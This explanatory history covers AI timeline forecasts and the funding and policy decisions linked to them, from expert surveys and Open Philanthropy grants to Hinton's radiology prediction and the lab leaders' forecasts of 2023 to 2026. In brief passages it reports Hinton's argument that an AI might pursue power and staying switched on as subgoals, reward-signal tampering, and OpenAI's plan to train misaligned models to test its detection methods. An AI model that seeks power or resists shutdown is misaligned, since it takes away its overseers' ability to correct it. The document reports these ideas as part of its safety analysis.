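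The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about automating every occupation, instead of every task, the time until a 50% chance rose from 45 years to 122. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two answers should have been much closer. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability. Forecasts differed by region too, with researchers from Asia expecting machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years and those from North America expecting it to take 74.

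| Survey | Replies | Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| The same question in 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2059 |

In the 2022 survey, conducted a few months before ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for human-level AI had hardly changed in six years. In the 2023 survey it moved up to 2047. The researchers had also been too cautious about some nearer milestones. In 2016 they expected machines to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in 2022.

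Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had already given reasons to distrust such dates in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which the Singularity Institute had helped to collect. More than a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade they were made in. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those in predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the common joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no good evidence for it.

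### Bostrom's book and Elon Musk's $10 million

The first large gift for AI safety research followed the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be extremely hard to control, and that people would need to solve this problem before building one. He reported the survey results, but wrote in the preface that his case did not assume a breakthrough was close or that anyone could predict when it would come. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

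In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. It then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people eventually signed, including many leading researchers. The letter cited recent progress in areas such as speech recognition and image classification, but it contained no forecast of human-level AI. Within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research grants, and by July the institute had chosen 37 projects to receive about $7 million.

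Musk had made a forecast of his own in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most, and said that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving. This forecast could have influenced his pledge two months later, but he did not give it as his reason, and Bostrom's book and the progress he had seen are also plausible explanations. "Something seriously dangerous" is also too vague for anyone to say whether the forecast failed.

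Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, drew the opposite conclusion about what to work on. His comparison with overpopulation on Mars was a claim about when the danger might arrive, but he also had a practical objection. He said the danger was so distant that "I don't know how to productively work on that" (quoted by Karnofsky). He considered the effect of automation on jobs a more pressing problem.

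### Open Philanthropy's 10%

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants. It was entering a tiny field; in an August 2015 report, it put the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

The following May, Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He considered this estimate only moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. The survey of highly cited researchers supported his estimate, since its median date for a 10% chance was 2024 and its mean was 2034. But Karnofsky gave the surveys little weight because he suspected that the people who answered them were unusually enthusiastic about AI, gave dates without much thought, and often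 failed to allow for the rapid influx of money and researchers into the field. He thought Ng's view was plausible for some kinds of AI but could find no systematic argument for it.

He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and the remaining technical problems. He described them as close friends and acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample. Much of his evidence came from undocumented conversations, so outsiders could not check it.

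Karnofsky was unusually explicit that this forecast influenced the decision. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote of the cause that, without the forecast, "we would not be prioritizing it as highly as we plan to". He explained that philanthropy often takes decades to pay off, so even a development 20 years away is urgent for a funder.

The forecast also changed his mind about technical research. He had believed that future AI would differ so much from existing systems that early work would probably be useless. That argument was much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also learned of open problems that seemed worth solving no matter when it arrived, such as how to keep a reinforcement learning system from tampering with its reward signal.

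The forecast date had less influence on which of AI's dangers Open Philanthropy chose. Karnofsky wanted to concentrate on misuse and on catastrophic accidents, including those in which a capable system pursued the wrong goal. He gave unemployment lower priority because it would probably develop gradually, was less likely to become a global catastrophe, and already received more attention. Someone who expected all these dangers in 2100 could have ranked them the same way.

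The decision has other explanations too. Later in 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that his new view of AI risk was connected with a higher opinion of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Most groups working on AI risk had ties to the movement. He worried that his advisers and this community might form an "echo chamber", and his team asked to talk with 35 other AI researchers, making a particular effort to find critics. Of the 25 who had talked to the team, fewer were strong sceptics than he had expected, but several prominent researchers who might have been strong sceptics declined to talk.

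### Had people always overhyped AI?

Karnofsky's critics could object that AI researchers had been too optimistic before, so people should expect the new forecasts to be too optimistic as well. Open Philanthropy asked Luke Muehlhauser to investigate, and he tried to find out how often the field had really made such forecasts and whether past errors could be used to correct new ones.

Muehlhauser found one main period of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973, which people often exaggerate. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. He did not deny the early failures, but the history looked less like the same mistake repeated than the objection implied.

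He was also wary of drawing lessons from the collected forecasts. About 70% came from three groups, one of which was the people Kruel interviewed. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and he suspected that people with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts. This possible bias equally weakens the claim that AI forecasters are always too optimistic and Armstrong and Sotala's finding that they favour dates about 20 years away.

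Muehlhauser's study therefore removed a simple reason to dismiss the 10% estimate, but it did not provide much evidence for the estimate. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Where AI forecasting stands today* used the study's findings to answer people who thought AI forecasts were generally overhyped.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant in the area so far. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about safety research, but the grant was for general support, and most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable.

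Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the grant partly by timing. It thought work on AI risk would matter far more if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It hoped a close partnership would give it some say in how OpenAI handled safety, make safety work more respectable, and help it respond to unforeseen developments.

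This is a documented link between a forecast and a large grant. But the case for the grant also depended on OpenAI becoming important and Karnofsky being able to influence it. Someone who expected the same timeline could have judged that the money would mainly speed up a dangerous technology. Open Philanthropy's judgement about OpenAI was also not entirely independent. Amodei, who had helped form Karnofsky's view of timelines, by then worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

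In October 2017 MIRI received a grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. This was an eighth of the grant to OpenAI, but at $1.25 million a year it exceeded MIRI's entire 2015 budget.

### Ajeya Cotra's model

By 2020 Open Philanthropy had a much more detailed way to estimate dates. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, presented a model that one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had built to forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system. She set a demanding standard: the software had to be able to make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. Her method, often called "biological anchors", had three main steps:

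1. Estimate how much computing the training would need with the methods of 2020. Modern AI systems learn by trial and error, so the cost rises with the size of the system and the length of each attempt. Cotra's main estimates assumed a system about ten times the size of a human brain, with attempts lasting anywhere from seconds to years. Others used different biological comparisons, including all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution.
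2. Project how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much developers would be willing to spend.
3. Find the year in which developers could afford the training, for each estimate in the first step, and combine the results into one probability distribution.

Hans Moravec had also compared computers with brains, to estimate when people could afford to run a machine as powerful as a brain. Cotra estimated when they could afford to train such a machine, which takes vastly more computing. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that she left a 10% chance that all her biological comparisons greatly underestimated the computing required.

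Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* estimated that in 2021, training a system larger than the brain on tasks that took days or months per attempt would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra thought developers might eventually spend $1 trillion or more. The cost would have to halve 20 times to fall to $1 trillion, which would take until 2051 if it halved every 18 months, or until 2036 if it halved every nine months.

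In Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Her own median was about 2050. Her draft was not an official forecast, and she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". Two years later she moved her median to 2040.

The model's main error was underestimating progress in algorithms. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared the model's assumptions, and those of a 2023 successor, with what happened from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had been close on the price of computing and on spending, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. The computing effectively available for training, which combines growth in computing with better algorithms, grew by a factor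 of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. With the corrected numbers, the successor model gives a date of 2030.

Cotra had admitted to doing "very little research" on this part. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities a transformative system would need. This was reasonable, but it made her estimate less accurate.

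### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) that forecasts like Cotra's had done serious damage. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI to take 30 years or more and had put the chance of utter ruin below 10%. He believed that these views controlled funding and crowded out better ones. He recalled staff telling him in person that the reports by Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith represented the outlook that would decide whether MIRI got money. He asked insiders to show him that people with shorter timelines and greater fears had held real power over grants before ChatGPT.

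He did not think a public 10% estimate was a defence. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of it going down within a week, just as a few passengers are starting to listen to someone telling them to get into the lifeboats.

Karnofsky, who had left the organisation in 2024, replied in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong. He acknowledged that in 2021 he had put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2060, and that he now put more than 50% on it by about 2031. But he did not accept that a poor prediction meant poor decisions. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". While he oversaw the AI work, from 2016 to 2022, he had spent significant time considering what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought that following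 the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted to put less effort into policy and hand out money as fast as possible.

Another commenter with knowledge of the staff's views thought most of the safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than the ones Yudkowsky described. Many of the staff had believed that such scenarios were easier to influence. Funding this work can be reasonable even for someone whose median forecast for AI's arrival is late. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving early, and a grant does ten times as much good in that case, the early scenario contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of expected benefit and the later ones contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. More than half the grant's expected benefit then comes from a scenario the funder considers unlikely.

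The evidence about Oxford also counts against Yudkowsky. In 2017 Toby Ord asked eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability distributions for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people, including Ord), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that several advisers close to Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years at the time.

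Yudkowsky also argued that if a funder tells applicants that AI is probably decades away and probably won't kill everyone, it will get papers that do more harm than good, partly because researchers understand what their funder wants to hear. But a researcher whose centre Open Philanthropy had supported recalled that a member of its staff had refused to share an opinion with his group, for fear that grantees would adapt their views to match. He agreed that the organisation's view around 2020 amounted to a median forecast of AI in about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, but doubted that this had much effect on its technical grants. He also accepted that some researchers might have conformed anyway.

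It is also unfair to judge the funder only against people with shorter timelines. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Her date may still prove less wrong than it looks, because she set such a high standard for the AI she was forecasting. The researcher Matthew Barnett wrote in the same discussion that his own median date for AI meeting that standard was around 2045.

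### What the grants can show

The order of events rules out the simplest version of Yudkowsky's charge. Cotra published her model four years after Open Philanthropy made AI a priority and three years after the grant to OpenAI, so it could not have caused either decision. In documents from 2016 and 2017, Open Philanthropy justified both by the possibility that AI would come within 20 years. Critics of OpenAI's later rush to build more powerful systems may believe the grant was a mistake, but Open Philanthropy did not make it because of an excessively long timeline.

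Open Philanthropy was already studying AI risk and funding research in 2015, the year before Karnofsky published the 10% forecast, so the order of events doesn't show that the forecast first got the funder interested in AI. Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, says in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that it started this work partly because AI could be transformative, a reason that doesn't depend on when that would happen. The forecast is much better evidence for why AI became such a high priority for the funder.

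MIRI's smaller grant is consistent with Yudkowsky's account and with other explanations. One commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. In that case, MIRI's reputation would have limited its funding even if the two organisations had agreed on timelines. The funder's advisers may also have held views that differed from the published forecasts. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly, because they feared attracting people to AI who would see its importance but ignore its dangers.

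A list of grants also leaves out the projects that Open Philanthropy rejected and those that researchers never proposed because they expected a rejection. Yudkowsky's claim is largely about these missing projects. To test it, someone would need the rejected applications and the internal discussions about them, especially from 2020 to 2022, when Cotra's model could have influenced decisions.

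## Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast and his later warnings about AI

In 2016, the year of Holden Karnofsky's cautious 10% forecast, Geoffrey Hinton made a much more confident one about radiology. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, systems that learn skills by analysing data. In 2012 he and two students built one that learned to identify common objects in photographs, and Google bought their company. His radiology forecast missed its deadline, and two years after that deadline he became the most prominent scientist to warn that AI could escape human control. His case is therefore a fairly direct test of how a failed forecast affects a later warning from the same person.

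### The forecast

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. *Is the Singularity Near?* gives a longer quotation, in which he added that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already". In *AI versus MD*, Mukherjee (2017) quotes him giving both estimates again.

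The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time. He now distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it, such as what else radiologists do.

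### What happened to radiologists

Hospitals did not take Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an economist says the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiologist jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

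Training has expanded too. American programmes offered 1,239 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026). However, APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, found that the number of applicants had fallen 15.5% since 2023. One radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that fear of AI might be discouraging medical students and could worsen the shortage. If so, forecasts like Hinton's may have done some harm, but the applicant figures don't show why fewer people applied.

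Meanwhile, AI tools for radiology multiplied. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

Hinton's forecast about what deep learning could do came partly true on some narrow tests within about a year, but radiologists kept their jobs. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

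### Why accurate image reading did not remove the job

Most of the approved programs look for one condition in one type of image. A program might find lung nodules on a chest scan but not a broken rib. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs, and know which to use, to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Programs also lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals that did not supply their training data, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), a summary of Mousa's article.

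Radiologists also spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They supervise scans, advise other doctors, talk to patients and teach. The population is ageing, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) notes that older people use medical imaging at least twice as much as everyone else. Between 2018 and early 2025, American radiologists' case loads rose by 25%.

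Reading scans is 36% of the work, so if AI halved the time it takes to read each one, the total work per case would fall by about 18%. If the number of cases then rose by 25%, and the other tasks rose with it, the total work would be 0.82 × 1.25, or about 1.03 times what it was. Hospitals would need slightly more radiologists than before, even though AI had made each scan much faster to read.

Payment rules and liability concerns also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the American government's health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. It is unclear who would be responsible if a program working alone missed a cancer. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm far more patients than one careless doctor could.

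Keeping both radiologists and AI also has a medical benefit, because people and machines make different mistakes. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a program that finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90%. The radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the program misses. If their mistakes were completely independent, the two together would miss only 0.5%. In practice the benefit is smaller, partly because AI can sway radiologists' judgment. One study found that even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing a wrong prediction from AI.

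### Hinton's explanations

Hinton has explained the error in several ways. He wrote in an email to Lohr, reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Two months later, in an interview transcribed as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. When the interviewer calculated that this meant 2031, Hinton would not commit to an exact factor.

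Hinton gave his fullest and most candid account of the forecast in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had not considered that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found work interpreting scans all day. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he calls his forecast "way early".

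This is more convincing than his claim that he was only talking about images. If he had thought radiologists would keep plenty of other work, he would have had little reason to say people should stop training them. He also told Big Technology that the remark was "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. He had said something similar at a hospital, but he made the famous remark on stage at a conference, and it is on video.

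### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May 2023. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton had long thought that AI systems handled language less well than people did. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more text, he began to think that the systems were better than the brain in some respects.

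In May 2023, Hinton tentatively predicted that AI would outsmart people in 5 to 20 years, having once expected it to take up to 50, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By April 2025 his range was 4 to 19 years. The predicted dates had hardly moved, from 2028–2043 to 2029–2044, although PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* (2025) called the new range a significant acceleration.

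In the Digital Watch interview he said digital minds might be superior because developers can run many copies of the same neural network on different data and then average what the copies have learned. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers can share trillions of bits this way, while a person passes on perhaps 100 bits in a sentence. He also said such a system might seek control, because an AI agent needs to set itself subgoals, and gaining power and staying switched on are useful subgoals for almost any task. He put the chance of a catastrophe for humanity at about 20% within 20 years, and described such numbers as "gut feelings".

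Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, changed his mind in the same months. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI, which many researchers had thought was decades or even centuries away, might be only a few years or decades away. In March, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton told NPR that he refused to sign because he thought the research would continue in China (Connecticut Public, 2023).

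On 30 May 2023 both men signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. The statement gave no date or probability, so people who disagreed about timelines could sign it.

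### Did the warnings move governments?

Officials wanted Hinton's advice. Within days of his resignation, Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to share it with the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk. But these requests are weak evidence that he changed any policy.

The British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, a week before the news of Hinton's resignation broke, so his resignation cannot explain the funding. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) describes the purpose as developing "safe and reliable" models to rival technologies like ChatGPT. Safety was part of the plan, but much of the aim was to give Britain its own capability. The release of ChatGPT the previous November explains the funding much better than anything Hinton said.

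By November the government had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, whose main job was to test advanced models for dangers. The scientists' warnings may have had more influence on this change of purpose than on the original budget. The best evidence is *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, in which Rishi Sunak (2023) quoted the Statement on AI Risk while explaining why his government was taking extreme risks seriously. He called losing control of AI one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases".

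A week later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good and Donald Michie had worked as codebreakers. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The participants also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, with Bengio as chair.

Sunak's quotation links the statement to his government's case for action, but it does not show that Hinton's shortened timeline contributed to the summit. Hundreds of other people had signed the statement, and Sunak had met the heads of the three leading AI companies six days before it appeared. ChatGPT had also made all these people easier to believe. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, credited the arrival of chatbots with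 starting the public debate. Improving language models had also changed Hinton's mind, so his warnings were partly a result of the same technology.

Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported complaints from some experts that the government was focusing the summit on speculative catastrophes over harms that AI was already causing. Hinton's record as a forecaster was not their main complaint.

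### How critics used the radiology forecast

People began checking Hinton's record as soon as he left Google. In *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a forum reader found only the radiology forecast and set its ten-year deadline at November 2026. The *Geoffrey Hinton* page of the online archive Boys Who Cried AI lists the forecast as having expired in 2021 and leaves out his remark about ten years.

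A physician writing in The New Republic in 2024 came closer to connecting the failed forecast with Hinton's warnings. The physician mentioned Hinton's growing reputation as an alarmist, then recalled Hinton's prediction of the end of radiology and called it "consequential".

Most critics, though, have used Hinton's radiology forecast to challenge predictions about jobs. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that people who predicted the end of radiology confused one task with the whole job. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, cited the forecast to question the idea that AI will wipe out whole occupations. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* advises scepticism about predictions that AI will soon replace doctors. Gans goes further and thinks the survival of such an exposed profession should make people more confident about work in general. However, radiology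 has unusual legal protection and growing demand. Hinton expects call-centre workers to fare much worse because cheaper answers will not make customers call much more often.

There is little evidence that officials or journalists stopped listening to Hinton because of the forecast. Politicians sought his advice in 2023, after its five-year deadline had passed, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Lohr treated the forecast as a lesson about employment. The Digital Watch interviewer asked about it after a long and respectful discussion of extinction. In late 2025, when he was stressing how uncertain the future was, Hinton told Obsolete for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that he had recently discussed the dangers with Shanghai's Communist Party secretary. His access shows that powerful people still took him seriously, but not how much they believed him. The public may have discounted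 his warnings in ways that nobody has measured.

The forecast may have helped radiologists prepare. Leaders at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, told Lohr that Hinton's warning and advances in image recognition had prompted them to study AI in 2016. By 2025 their radiology department had a 40-person AI team and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the forecast.

### What one profession says about loss of control

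Hinton's forecast failed mainly for reasons to do with how hospitals work, and most of these, such as patients' demand for scans, have little bearing on whether people can control a machine smarter than they are. The rule that a doctor must make the final reading is a safeguard of sorts, but Hinton fears that advanced AI could manipulate the people in charge of such safeguards.

In both his radiology forecast and his later warnings, Hinton saw how quickly neural networks were improving and extended the trend. "Take the difference and propagate it forwards", he told Metz. In 2016 he misjudged what institutions would do with the new capability. Loss of control could also depend on institutions' decisions, such as whether companies and armies give AI systems access to money, computers and weapons. Hinton has no more special knowledge of those decisions than he had of radiology, so his 2016 error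 is a fair reason to be wary of his dates and his 20% estimate.

The radiology forecast is much weaker evidence that Hinton always expects too much too soon. For most of his career he thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away, and he now believes that estimate was far too long. If AGI takes three times as long as he predicted in 2023, his range of 5 to 20 years becomes 15 to 60 years, or 2038 to 2083. People would have much more time to prepare, but children alive today could still face the danger he describes.

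## Lab leaders' timetables and the safety plans built on them, 2023 to 2026

Five weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". The company set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

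Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Sutskever was one of the two students who had worked with Geoffrey Hinton on the 2012 image-recognition system. He and Leike argued that the usual way of training AI to behave well would stop working, because it relied on people to judge a system's answers, and people could not reliably judge the work of a machine much cleverer than they were.

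Their plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To check that they could trust this automated researcher, they would:

1. train it with the help of other AI systems, which would assist people in judging work too difficult for them to check alone;
2. search automatically for bad behaviour, and for suspicious patterns inside the network;
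3. deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their methods detected them.

The plan therefore relied on a second forecast that an automated researcher of roughly human ability would exist well before July 2027. OpenAI later set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, so the four-year goal was too ambitious even by the company's newer timetable.

The idea of automating alignment research has held up better than the predicted dates. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes giving a similar problem to a group of AI agents. The researchers measured how far each attempt closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents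 closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### The missing computing power

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, just after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

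One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply doubled every year and the team used 5% of the 2023 amount annually, the team's share of the total would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

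In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after that. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Leike wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

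Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing. This is defensible because researchers quickly find out whether their methods work on existing systems, but OpenAI had created the team because it expected such methods to fail on much more capable ones.

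The boardroom dispute and the competition for chips explain the team's end better than a change of forecast does, because there is no sign that OpenAI's leaders had begun to expect superintelligence later. The forecast helped produce a public promise and a new team, but managers reassessed the team's computing budget every quarter, and outsiders could not see what they decided.

### Dario Amodei's dates

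Dario Amodei, whose views had helped shape Open Philanthropy's 10% forecast, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In 2025 the leaders of the two companies made these dated forecasts:

| Made | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will be writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI "may" be writing "essentially all" code | March 2026 |
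| March 2025 | Anthropic: "powerful AI" will emerge | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2026 to 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: AI that does research at the level of an intern | September 2026 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |

Amodei made the forecast about code on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). "I think we'll be there in three to six months", he said. He expected programmers to keep some of the work at first, such as deciding what a program should do and whether its design was secure. He appealed to comparative advantage, as Herbert Simon had, but unlike Simon he thought machines would eventually take over these "little islands" too.

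The forecast failed across the industry. When its six months ended, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Its answer was an F, with an estimate that AI had written only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the estimate is far below the 90% forecast.

Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote, on average, about 50% of the company's merged code, which is code added to its shared codebase. Its author, who works on AI safety, was more troubled by Amodei's failure to correct the record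 than by the aggressive forecast.

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's official figure for May was lower, at more than 80% of merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The official figure is more reliable because Anthropic specified what it was counting. So even at Anthropic, the share was somewhere above 80% after 14 months, more than twice the longest time Amodei had allowed.

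The share of code is also a poor measure of progress, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) fairly judged it too facile but said it might well be right about lines of code. The commentator had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it.

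Anthropic told the White House in a set of recommendations that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a person can, work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. But in the same month Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70% or 80% confident that models of this kind were two, three or "maybe four years" away, which would mean 2027 to 2029.

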